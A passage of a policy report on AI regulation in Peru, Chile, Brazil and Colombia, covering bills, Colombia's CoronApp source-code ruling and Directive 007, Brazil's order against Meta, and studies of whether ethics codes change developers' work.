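The flow of new instruments may now be slowing. The database has only 26 for the first half of 2026, about a quarter of the previous year's pace. Gutiérrez said in July that the "tsunami" had not subsided, and he may be right if the researchers haven't recorded the latest bills yet. Brazil, Colombia and Peru also held elections in 2026, which leave less time for legislation.

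### Peru's law and regulation

In July 2023, Peru enacted Law 31814, a short law similar in substance to an ethics framework. It promotes AI, states some principles and names the government's digital secretariat as the national authority. Gianfranco Mejía of Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas, the seminar's other speaker, said it contains no concrete obligations.

The obligations came with the regulation that the government published on 9 September 2025. Its first draft, in May 2024, covered only the public sector. A second draft that November covered everyone, and Mejía thought its demands on companies went further than a law meant to promote AI could support. The final version also covers everyone but asks more of public bodies. It sorts systems into three levels:

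- **Undue risk:** prohibited.
- **High risk:** allowed with restrictions.
- **Acceptable risk:** subject only to the general principles and rules.

Public bodies must assess the impact of a high-risk AI system, including whom it might harm, but for companies the assessment is voluntary. The digital secretariat checks on public bodies and reports to the Comptroller General, but it cannot inspect or sanction companies. Several other bodies do that, including sector regulators, the consumer and competition agency, the data protection authority and the cybercrime police, so a company may face no check if each leaves the matter to another.

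The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) takes a much more favourable view. It credits Peru's regulation with enforceable obligations under 13 of the index's indicators, the widest coverage of any country in the Global South, and describes impact assessments for high-risk AI as mandatory without mentioning that companies are exempt. When the index came out in July 2026, the regulation had been in force since 22 January, but hardly anyone yet had to meet its obligations, because the deadlines run from September 2026 to September 2030.

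Those duties may also be open to challenge. A government regulation can fill in the details of a law, but it normally can't create bans and obligations that have no basis in the law. Mejía expects companies to make this argument once the duties apply to them. Congress could remove the problem by putting the main obligations into the law itself, though it already has close to fifty AI bills to consider.

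Peru approved its AI strategy only in April 2026 and has still not issued ethics guidelines. The regulation's principles on human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination partly fill the gap, and Mejía considers them the closest thing Peru has to such guidelines. He blames the earlier lack of a strategy for disconnected investments in technology, duplicated work and weak monitoring. He may be right about Peru, but the governments of Brazil and Colombia had strategies and still could not say how much they had achieved.

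Peru's law also followed some soft law. The country had signed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and sent the OECD a draft strategy in 2021, so officials were familiar with the international texts well before Congress acted.

### Chile's general bill

Chile's 2021 policy did not propose a general AI law. Zaror explained that its drafters wanted to rely instead on good laws about data protection, cybersecurity and digital government. This resembles what the critics suspect, since a government with an ethics policy chose not to regulate AI as such. But the government planned to rely on those binding laws, not on ethics alone.

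Members of Congress introduced a general bill anyway, in 2023. Zaror considered it technically weak. When it began to advance, President Boric's government proposed a replacement in 2024 that largely followed the structure of the EU's AI Act. As supporters of soft law would expect, a government with an established AI policy drafted a binding law, but it did so to take control of a bill that others had started.

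That text has four risk levels. It bans social scoring, harmful behavioural manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, real-time facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order face stricter duties, and a new supervisory body could audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or about $1.4 million, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026).

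Zaror's main objections concern how foreign rules fit with Chilean law. The bill takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD. Many technical experts find that definition too broad, and it determines what the whole law covers. The bill also leaves compensation to the general rules of the civil code, although Chile already has special rules for some kinds of harm. Under its traffic law, for example, a victim can sometimes claim compensation without proving negligence. If a self-driving car injured someone, it would be unclear which rules applied.

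President Kast's government does not want the European model. In T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the inherited bill "incongruent" and looked to the United States and Singapore instead. By October she was preparing a version without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Experts interviewed in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) warned that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

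The finance ministry and the president's legislative and political advisers also raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft, including the cost of a tax break that would let technology firms write off 100% of their investments early, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The Senate's science committee grew tired of waiting and in November unanimously approved the existing bill in principle. That vote mainly opened the way to amendments, which the committee required by 4 December.

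The government filed its replacement that day. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) reports that the text would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, concentrate on the state's own role, and leave penalties to other laws. The tax incentives are still open to debate. If the Senate accepts this version, Chile will have moved over more than three years from a European-style bill to one much closer to Peru's 2023 law.

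### Brazil's Bill 2338/2023

Brazilian legislators began proposing AI bills before the government had its 2021 strategy. The bills that the Federal Senate considered together with Bill 2338 include two from 2019 and one from 2020, so the strategy can't have prompted those three.

Bill 21/2020, which came to the Senate from the Chamber of Deputies, was to establish foundations, principles and guidelines for AI, according to its title in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). The commission of jurists then worked on texts to replace the bills before the Senate, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338 in 2023. Congress in effect began with a bill of principles and moved on to one with duties and penalties. This is the best evidence in the region that principles can lead to firmer rules, but these principles were in a bill, not a government framework.

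Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 on 10 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments and a deal between the parties. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill would classify systems by their impact on people's lives and fundamental rights. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the bill's categories of excessive and high risk, an assessment before a system reaches the market, and a national regulatory system with the power to impose penalties.

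The bill emphasizes rights, whereas the 2021 strategy relied on ethical standards, so it is hard to read the bill as the strategy put into law.

The bill then stalled in the Chamber. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said the rapporteur was still writing his report and a vote would depend on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 others attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The electoral court did not need to wait for Congress, so companies had to meet its requirements for the 2026 campaign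 immediately.

### Colombia's shelved bills

Colombian legislators have introduced AI bills since 2020, a year after the government's first AI policy, but many have been shelved. The constitution makes this likely because it bars Congress from considering a bill in more than two annual sessions. Shelved bills have often run out of time rather than been voted down, and their supporters have to start again.

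Colombia's Congress did pass a narrow law in 2025. Law 2502 increases the penalty for using AI to impersonate someone, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in July 2026. Mejía thinks it is more clearly drafted than Peru's equivalent. The law draws little on the nine principles in the country's Ethical Framework, most of which concern how organisations should design and use their systems.

The framework had more influence on the 2022 decree on digital transformation, which adopted some of the framework's contents and did not go through Congress. This is probably the easiest way for soft law to become binding, because a ministry can turn its own guidance into a decree without persuading a legislature. But a decree can't do much that existing law doesn't already allow.

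Gutiérrez and Hurtado see a similar pattern across the region, where narrow reforms pass and take effect more easily than general laws, most of which are still pending. One argument for narrow reforms, from Zaror, is that existing law already covers many of the problems AI causes, so legislators can focus on the actual gaps. But narrow reforms tend to address harms that voters can see, such as deepfakes, and are less likely to address cases where an algorithm causes someone to be wrongly refused a benefit.

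### Where the clauses came from

Some provisions in these texts have a recognisable source, and others could have come from several places.

| Provision | Where it appears | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that increase with risk | Brazil's bill, Chile's 2024 text, Peru's regulation | EU AI Act |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Chile's 2024 text, Peru's regulation | EU AI Act |
| A supervisory body with penalties | Brazil's bill, Chile's 2024 text | EU AI Act |
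| Definition of an AI system | Chile's 2024 text | OECD, perhaps by way of the AI Act |
| Ban on social scoring | Chile's 2024 text | UNESCO or the AI Act |
| Impact assessment before use | Brazil's bill, Peru's regulation | UNESCO or the AI Act |
| Transparency, human oversight, fairness | Brazil's bill, Peru's regulation | Any of the three |

The ban on manipulation is the clearest case of borrowing. Peru's regulation prohibits systems that influence decisions through subliminal or deliberately misleading techniques. That wording is very close to the EU AI Act's, and two drafters are unlikely to have chosen it independently. The source of its definition of AI is harder to trace, because the EU drew on the OECD's definition.

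UNESCO's text has influenced regional declarations more visibly than laws. The 2023 Santiago Declaration adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, but the declaration is not binding.

The obligations in the bills come mostly from the EU's AI Act. Much of the general vocabulary comes from the OECD and UNESCO texts, but the AI Act contains it too. Legislators could therefore have written very similar bills even if their governments had never published an ethics framework. In *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the International Bar Association, Deslandes (2026) also presents the region as following the EU.

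Bills that followed the EU's AI Act still differed from it. Smart (2025) compared bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru and found varied models and different degrees of coherence. The *Comparative Table* (2025) from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, shows that an Argentine bill has the AI Act's four risk levels but would require every system to be registered and assessed for impact before sale. The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. The Argentine rule would be hard to enforce in a country with no AI regulator because it would cover spelling checkers as well as systems that rank job applicants.

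Brazil and Chile have proposed unusually demanding rules for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only four countries outside the EU with bills that would make providers evaluate their models, assess systemic risks and report incidents: Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Chile would probably leave this group if its government's new text were adopted.

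### Whether early frameworks brought earlier laws

| Country | First national AI policy or strategy | Legislation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | November 2019 | Bills since 2020 | No general law; a narrow law on impersonation |
| Brazil | April 2021 | Bills since 2019 | Bill 2338 passed by the Senate, pending in the Chamber |
| Chile | October 2021 | General bill since 2023 | In the Senate, with a government replacement filed on 4 December |
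| Peru | April 2026, after a 2021 draft | Law in July 2023 | Law and regulation in force, with duties phased in to 2030 |

Peru was the last country to adopt a strategy but the first to pass a law. FPF's *AI Regulation in Latin America*, which also covers Argentina and Mexico, lists Peru as the only one of six countries to have passed its law. Even if the date of a strategy made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that the only country to legislate was also the last to adopt a strategy, so no statistical method can draw much from this result.

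The result also depends on what counts as a law. Peru comes first if any statute on AI counts. None of the four countries has passed a statute that imposes concrete duties on companies, though Brazil is closest. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, a 2025 paper, warns that loose definitions of "AI regulation" mislead the public worldwide and create a false sense of safety.

The same paper describes a worldwide shift from voluntary guidelines to binding rules. Latin American countries would probably have joined that shift even without their own frameworks, so the supporters' claim is hard to confirm even where a law follows a framework.

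There is little direct evidence for the critics' claim either. Lincolao dropped the European model on the grounds that it would hold back investment and innovation, not that Chile's ethics policy was enough. Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate. Politicians may have motives they don't mention, and a minister who already has an AI policy to show may feel less pressure to support a difficult bill. Testing this would require records of how ministries advised Congress on particular bills and whether they cited their frameworks when they asked for more time.

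## What courts and regulators have enforced

In February 2025 Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the health ministry to hand over the source code of a pandemic app, and ordered three public bodies to write transparency guidelines for algorithms the state uses. The judges cited the OECD and UNESCO texts but decided the case under the constitution and a 2014 law on access to information. Brazil's data protection authority likewise relied on a general privacy law in 2024, when it barred Meta for two months from training AI on Brazilians' posts. Chilean regulators have mostly issued guidance, and there is no known case of them using one of their few binding powers over algorithms.

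### The request for CoronApp's source code

Colombia's government used CoronApp to track the spread of COVID-19. People reported their symptoms in the app, which could also use their phones' location and Bluetooth signals to trace contacts. By December 2020, people had downloaded it almost 13.5 million times.

On 6 August 2020 a citizen, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía, asked the National Digital Agency for the app's source code and the record of changes to it. He did not ask for anyone's personal data. The agency refused in October and again in November. It argued that publication would put users' data at risk, that the app was still changing, and that another public body, the National Health Institute, held the copyright.

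Upegui then filed a *tutela*, a fast-track claim that anyone in Colombia can bring to protect a fundamental right. Two courts rejected it. The first judge favored caution because the technical risk was unclear. The appeal court consulted its own computer staff, who reported that the code contained no personal data but might reveal security flaws.

The Constitutional Court selected the case in June 2021 and ruled on 26 February 2025, more than four and a half years after the original request. By then the health ministry had replaced CoronApp with another app and retired that one too. The ruling came too late to constrain a pandemic tool, so it mattered mainly for other systems.

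Upegui made the request when Colombia's Ethical Framework was only a consultant's draft, so the framework did not prompt the request. In February 2022, four months after the government launched the final framework with transparency among its principles, the ministry still told the Court that it did not intend to publish the code. It classed the code as a critical asset and said that exposing it could affect the ministry's security.

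### How the judges decided the case

The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025) is based on the constitutional right to see public documents and on Law 1712 of 2014, which sets out how that right works. Public bodies must normally release the information they hold. A body that refuses because of possible harm must pass a four-part test and carries the burden of proof.

| What the agency had to show | What the judges found |
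|---|---|
| Secrecy serves a legitimate aim | Yes: privacy, public health and copyright are all legitimate concerns |
| One of the exceptions in Law 1712 applies | The agency named none, and only privacy could have qualified |
| Disclosure would cause present, probable and specific harm | No: the agency described only general and hypothetical risks |
| The harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure | The agency had not weighed the two |

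The second failure alone established that the agency had violated Upegui's right. Law 1712 has an exception for trade secrets but not for copyright, and a public body held the copyright anyway. The public health exception applies only if another rule expressly forbids disclosure, and none did.

The judges then examined the privacy argument because the Court had never considered it for source code. They found that the code and the users' data were separate, since a properly built app keeps personal data in a protected database. A fraudster can also imitate an app without its code. The agency had acknowledged to the Court that developers could publish code and still keep the data safe.

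The judges also found that practice abroad weakened the agency's case. They cited a European study in which 25 of 27 national contact-tracing apps were open source, and noted that Brazil and Ecuador had published their code. CoronApp's Android version was itself based on open-source software whose licence required developers to share their changes.

The judges asked for "meaningful" transparency, or enough information for people to understand and assess a system. They did not rule that the state must publish all its code. A public body may sometimes have good reason to explain a system instead of releasing its code, for example to protect national security or a supplier's trade secrets. It can also remove sensitive passages from the code or make the applicant promise not to use it commercially.

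### How the judgment uses soft law

The judges discussed the OECD and UNESCO recommendations in two paragraphs, treating them as soft law that Colombia had accepted. They took from the OECD text the principle that people affected by a decision should be able to understand how a system reached it, and from UNESCO's the more specific point that transparency may require sharing code or datasets where there are serious threats to human rights. They did not mention Colombia's own Ethical Framework in this passage.

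The two recommendations support a conclusion that the judges had other grounds for. Neither is part of the harm test, and the OECD text would have been a poor substitute for it. The OECD asks for a plain explanation only where this is feasible and useful, so the digital agency could have replied that publication was not feasible, whereas Law 1712 required it to prove that publication would do specific harm.

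The World Health Organization's May 2020 ethical guidance on contact-tracing apps, a different piece of soft law, mattered more. It recommended publishing the apps' source code. The judges returned to this advice when they applied the harm test, and observed that many governments had published their code without exposing users' data. The guidance was useful because it dealt with exactly this kind of app and recommended a specific action.

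The judges also wrote that Colombia had no binding national rules on the use of these tools in public management or the resulting transparency duties. Yet public bodies already had such duties under the 2022 decree, which adopted some of the Ethical Framework's contents and was its clearest route into binding law. The judges may have overlooked the decree or thought it too limited to count.

### From the judgment to Joint Directive 007

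The Court gave the health ministry 15 working days to deliver the code with its full history, and told it to secure users' data. It also ordered the state's judicial school to include algorithmic transparency in its training. In its broadest order, the Court told the National Digital Agency, the Procuraduría (the inspector general's office, which disciplines public officials) and the Defensoría (the ombudsman) to issue guidelines for the whole state within six months.

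Digital rights groups took part at both stages. The Colombian organisation Karisma, Derechos Digitales and a press freedom foundation had filed arguments in the case. In August 2025, Karisma commented on the draft guidelines in its *Comentarios* (2025). Simmons found a similar pattern with human rights treaties, where activists used a binding text in court and then pressed for more, though here the binding text was a national law.

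As a result, the Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo issued *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* on 30 September 2025. It applies to all public bodies, in every branch and at every level of the state, and to political parties and private organisations that perform public functions. It covers AI, other automated decision systems, and apps that collect sensitive data to trace contacts or monitor risks. This last category clearly comes from CoronApp.

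For each system, a body must publish nine pieces of information and update them yearly. These include the system's purpose and stage of development, the kinds of data it uses, who built it, and whom to contact to object to a decision. A body that drops a system has three months to publish the date and its reasons. Before a conversation starts, a chatbot must disclose that it is automated.

Stricter rules apply to seven kinds of use:

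- deciding who gets benefits, jobs or services
- predicting risks such as crime, fraud or dropping out of school
- profiling individuals or groups
- inferring emotions
- helping to provide services to children, minorities, migrants and other vulnerable groups
- predicting or diagnosing disease
- accompanying people with mental illness

Before deploying one of these systems, a body must analyse the likely harms and publish at least a summary of the analysis. The body doesn't have to audit the system after deployment, but it must publish the results of any audit it carries out. These rules would fill most of the gaps in the region's algorithm registers.

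| Missing from the region's registers | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | A contact for every system, and the full procedure for high-risk ones |
| Risks | For high-risk systems, the main findings on harm and the steps taken to reduce it |
| Legal basis | For high-risk systems, a justification, which may be technical or administrative instead of legal |
| Outside evaluation | For high-risk systems, the results of any audit |

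The directive's requirements for contracts are weaker. Under Article 23, public bodies must include clauses that "urge" suppliers to provide the required information and follow good practice, so a supplier who declines has not clearly broken the contract. Chile's former bidding terms required suppliers to hand over documentation on bias, a duty that is much easier to enforce. The directive's weak wording may help explain why Colombia's procurement researchers found it insufficient to guide purchasing.

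Source code is also treated more cautiously than Upegui might have hoped. A body that receives a request for source code must decide case by case whether to release it or give a meaningful explanation instead. This follows the Court's reasoning, but it leaves the first decision to a body that may prefer secrecy.

The Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo define a directive as binding within the administration, although it does not create rights or duties as directly as an individual decision would. The articles on disclosure, contracts and reporting set no fines. Their force comes mainly from the underlying access-to-information law and the Procuraduría's power to discipline officials. That is stronger backing than most ethics frameworks have, but enforcement depends on the Procuraduría being willing to open cases.

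### The first signs of compliance

Public bodies had six months to comply with the directive. The law firm Cuatrecasas gave its clients 30 March 2026 as the deadline in *Principio de Transparencia Algorítmica en el sector público* (2025). Banco de la República, the central bank, posted an inventory of its algorithms on a page last modified that day, and cited the directive as the reason. The bank is unlikely to have picked that date by chance, so this is good evidence that the directive changed what this one institution published, or at least when.

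Another response was to report having nothing to disclose. The Agencia de Renovación del Territorio, an agency for areas affected by the armed conflict, states in its *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* that it uses no AI or automated decision systems, and cites the directive. A public declaration is better than silence because someone can later prove it wrong. But it still needs checking, since some Chilean bodies have wrongly denied using such systems.

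The Victims' Unit, which serves people harmed by the conflict, went further and examined itself. Unidad para las Víctimas' *Informe de Seguimiento IA UARIV* (2026) reports that its internal control office wrote to the officials in charge of information technology on 14 May 2026 as part of a review of AI. The concerns included algorithmic transparency, human supervision and compliance with ethical principles. Internal reviews take staff time and can embarrass the managers under review, so a body that only wanted to look compliant would have had little reason to do one. The review came about six weeks after the deadline, so a connection is plausible but not established.

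These three bodies are a tiny part of the Colombian state and are probably unusually conscientious. The yearly survey should give a much better picture. Every body covered by the directive must complete it between 5 September and 5 February, and the three institutions are to publish the results, including as open data, on 5 or 6 March.

The first results were due in March 2026, but there is no sign that the institutions published them. The timetable may partly explain this, because the first survey was due to close almost two months before the general compliance deadline, and bodies could argue that they did not yet have to answer. That argument will not apply to the survey that opened in September 2026. If the institutions that enforce the rule do not publish that survey's results in March 2027, they will be in breach of the rule themselves.

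When the survey results appear, researchers can compare them with the 355 active automated systems that Universidad de los Andes had found in the Colombian public sector by 2025. If both counts define a system the same way, a much lower survey figure would suggest that public bodies had failed to recognise or disclose what they use.

*Caracterización de 125 Chatbots en el Sector Público Colombiano* (Castellanos-Sánchez, 2025) also provides a baseline for chatbots. It described 125 of them in November 2025, four months before the deadline, and analysed them against the judgment and the directive. Someone could now open the same chatbots and check which ones identify themselves as automated. This would take a few days and would test conduct without relying on what officials report.

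### Brazil's order against Meta

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could use public posts from Facebook and Instagram to train generative AI. On 2 July the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop, with a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The authority gave four grounds:

- Meta lacked an adequate legal basis for using the data.
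- It had not explained the change clearly enough.
- It made it too hard for people to object.
- It used the data of children and teenagers without proper safeguards.

All four fall under Brazil's 2018 general data protection law. They overlap with the OECD's principles on privacy and transparency, but the law is older than those principles. The government's 2021 AI strategy could not have supplied the grounds either, because it set out no ethical principles.

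The daily fine was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but the order also blocked something Meta wanted to do. Meta suspended some of its generative AI tools in Brazil during the dispute. On 30 August the ANPD lifted the ban after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users, make it easier to opt out, let people without accounts opt out too, and exclude the data of under-18s while the case continued.

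The order therefore changed how Meta collected data and whom it informed, but it did not prevent the training. Meta would still have used the posts of people who missed the notice or did not understand it. Even so, Meta changed its conduct within two months of a regulator's decision, which is much clearer evidence of effect than anything the Brazilian strategy has produced on ethics.

A later case concerned Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In January 2026 the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat jointly recommended that X stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. The three institutions acted under powers they already held, while the general AI bill was still waiting in the Chamber of Deputies.

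### Chile's guidance and its unused power

Chile has relied more on guidance than on legislation. *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (Guerra, 2026), a paper for the country's legislators, describes a gradual, sector-by-sector approach based on official letters, ethics codes and recommendations. The guidance includes ethical criteria for judges on the use of AI.

In 2022 Chile's national consumer agency, SERNAC, issued a circular on how existing consumer law applies to companies that use AI. The circular is not binding, but companies are reportedly following it widely. They have good reason to, because SERNAC can sue them under the law it interprets, and the circular indicates how the agency would argue.

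Labour inspectors seem to have a stronger power. A 2022 law on people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, allows inspectors to examine the algorithms that the platforms use. As of July 2026, no inspector was known to have done so.

The consumer circular and the platform law are a poor test of whether soft law works better than hard law in Chile. A company can often follow the circular by changing its terms and notices, whereas inspecting an algorithm requires engineers, access to data and probably a dispute over trade secrets. Reports of wide compliance are also weaker evidence than a count of companies that changed a system. The platform law may have deterred some abuses without an inspection, though the deterrent is weak if nobody uses the power to inspect.

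The access-to-information law has been used more. In the Transparency Council's 2025 test, the undersecretariat for healthcare networks replied late, and Radio Nuevo Mundo reported that bodies including the National Health Fund, the social security institute and the electoral service gave incomplete answers. These failures breached a legal duty, unlike ignoring the Council's voluntary recommendations.

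Chile's new data protection law may matter more than any of these. Congress passed it in 2024, to take effect on 1 December 2026. It creates a specialised agency that can impose fines, and gives people rights over fully automated decisions about them. Even if the law took effect on schedule, the agency would have had its powers for only a few days by early December, so it is too soon to expect a decision about AI.

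### Whether the frameworks supplied the ideas

The Colombian and Brazilian decisions rested mainly on existing law. The Court could have left out both paragraphs on the OECD and UNESCO texts and still found for Upegui, because the digital agency had failed the statutory test. Brazil's authority had a law that set out duties, a procedure and daily fines. Peña Valenzuela argues in *From Code to Constitution* that the Colombian judgment and an earlier one, T-323 of 2024, are bringing AI under constitutional law, so that judges assess automated systems by their effect on fundamental rights.

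A 2014 law on public documents does not mention algorithms, so supporters of the frameworks can reasonably reply that judges had to get the idea of "algorithmic transparency" from somewhere before they could apply the law to it. The judges and the drafters of Directive 007 cited sources for their main concepts, so this can be checked.

| Concept | Where it appears | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency | Judgment and directive | Academic studies, including work by Chile's GobLab and by Gutiérrez and Castellanos Sánchez |
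| Automated decision system | Directive | A Canadian government directive |
| Systems that the rules exclude | Directive | GobLab's 2021 study with Chile's Transparency Council |
| AI system | Directive | OECD |
| Explainability | Directive | UNESCO's draft guidelines for courts |
| Active and passive disclosure | Directive | A 2025 report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group |

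The OECD and UNESCO supplied some of the ideas. The directive covers any system that uses AI, so the OECD's definition of AI helps decide which systems a public body must disclose. But the central concept, algorithmic transparency, came from researchers, and the Court presented a Canadian rule, not an ethics framework, as a good example of what the Colombian guidelines could look like.

The references to GobLab are also unusually firm evidence of borrowing between countries. The drafters in Bogotá quoted a Chilean study word for word when deciding which systems to leave out, and credited it in a footnote. Two oversight bodies in Colombia borrowed from a university and an oversight body in Chile, without involving either country's AI ministry.

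None of the directive's definitions come from Colombia's Ethical Framework. In the preamble, the drafters describe the Framework as a way of carrying out the OECD's recommendation and also cite CONPES 4144, but such a mention is weak evidence of influence. The preamble also makes clear that the directive exists because the Constitutional Court ordered it.

The framework might still have had some influence that doesn't show in the footnotes. The technology ministry, which had worked on AI policy for years, helped with the directive, and its officials may have absorbed the framework's ideas without citing them. Invima, the food and medicines regulator, lists the directive, CONPES 4144, a national ethics guide and a circular from the data protection regulator alongside binding laws. An official using such a list may follow an ethics guide because it appears next to rules that carry penalties.

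Enforcers in Colombia are also writing new soft law. The data protection regulator, SIC, has drafted a circular on election campaigns that covers synthetic content. It rejected an objection from the Fundación para el Estado de Derecho that voters are not consumers in need of protection from political advertising. This dispute was over a draft, so it is not yet enforcement. In September 2026 the ombudsman, which had co-written Directive 007, published an ethics guide for public defenders. Radio Santa Fe's *Defensoría presenta guía sobre el uso ético de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports its central rule, that AI may support a defence but never decide on a person's rights.

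This new soft law has firmer support than the 2021 framework had, because a public defender who ignores it may also be violating a client's constitutional rights. The principles that authorities have enforced so far, transparency and privacy, were also backed by existing laws, which gave people rights they could claim and a body that could order a remedy. Principles such as inclusion and social benefit are harder to enforce this way. For example, neither T-067 nor Directive 007 requires Colombia's technology ministry to finish its overdue standards for inclusive AI.

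## Whether developers and vendors work differently

Engineers settle many ethical questions when they choose training data, decide what to test and write documentation, before a regulator sees the system. No known study has measured whether a national framework changed how developers in Latin America make these choices. The best evidence from the region comes from Chile, where many vendors knew little about AI ethics until a public buyer started asking for it.

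### How a framework could reach an engineer

Engineers probably learn about a framework through a client, a company lawyer or a teacher, since few are likely to read a government policy out of curiosity. Each of these three routes should leave different evidence.

| Route | How it would work | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Client's requirement | A buyer writes a principle into a contract | Tender clauses, and bias reports that the vendor hands over |
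| Fear of liability | Lawyers expect a court or regulator to use the framework when interpreting a law | Legal advice that cites it, and projects that change after legal review |
| Training | Universities and employers teach the framework | Better work from people who took the course than from similar people who did not |
| Professional norms | Engineers come to see bias testing as part of doing the job well | Tests that no client or law required |
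| Reputation | A company fears bad publicity or wants to look responsible | Public commitments, and costly changes after criticism |

A national framework's influence on developers and vendors is easiest to trace when it comes through a client's requirement, because there is a contract to check. Influence through professional norms is the hardest to trace, since an engineer in São Paulo who tests for bias may have learned to do so from an American company's guidelines.

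Engineers also don't make all the decisions. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that the business usually decides whether to build a tool at all, so a framework that reached only engineers would come too late to stop a bad project.

### Experiments on codes and reminders

The best-known experiment on ethics codes for developers predates most of the region's frameworks. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards, and the other half that it was built on the code of ethics of the Association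 for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. The second group also saw a short version of the code.

Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of which came from dilemmas that developers had posted online. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of them, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

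Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = 0.013). But the researchers did not control who had heard of the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

The null result is limited evidence that the code has no effect. With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. People may also act differently at work than they say they would in a questionnaire.

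Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, looked at actual work instead. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course and the rest freelancers, each built an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from details on a job application. The researchers randomly gave them one of four starting points:

- training data from an unrepresentative sample of people
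- training data without that problem
- the unrepresentative data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for it

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting more effort into their algorithms. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the group given the guide ended up with worse algorithms than the group given only the reminder.

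A national framework closely resembles the reminder, and guidance such as MinTIC's is closer to the technical guide. If the results carry over to Latin America, a ministry could probably improve fairness more by giving its supplier representative data than a list of principles. Whether they carry over is quite uncertain, because most participants had little work experience and were doing a graded assignment.

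Experiments like these are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found only two that used controlled experiments.

### What developers elsewhere say

Most of the studies in the review rely on interviews and surveys, mainly in the United States and Europe. Between 2019 and 2022, many developers told researchers that they had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Since 2023, more developers have described regular bias testing and documentation. These are largely developers' own accounts, and those who volunteer for such studies probably care more about ethics than most developers do.

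Australia is the closest parallel to the Latin American cases, because its government's AI Ethics Principles are also voluntary. According to Deng and colleagues, several studies found that the principles had shaped Australian developers' awareness of fairness, transparency and accountability. So a national framework without legal force can reach engineers, but getting them to act on it is harder. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 found that the available guidance and tools were too general for the task.

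Laws and customers helped developers get support from their managers. Developers cited legal risk when they asked for time and money, and work on explaining models progressed once customers asked for it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already concluded that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. But regulation has limits. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

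### What is known about developers in Latin America

No known survey from 2024–2026 measured whether developers in Brazil, Chile, Colombia or Mexico had heard of their national framework or used it. Researchers don't seem to have looked for an effect, so the lack of evidence doesn't show whether the frameworks had one.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from interviews at one large South American software company. De Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos (2024) interviewed 25 people on four AI projects there in June and July 2024 for *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*. The company, whose country they do not name, has more than 1,200 employees, and its clients include governments.

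Developers often talked about fairness, inclusion and reliability. They balanced their datasets, tested repeatedly and tried to involve people from under-represented groups. Transparency and accountability came up less, and privacy did not come up at all. One participant admitted that the team had never had a separate stage for checking its model for bias. The main obstacles were practical. Good data was expensive, and correcting bias competed with deadlines and budgets.

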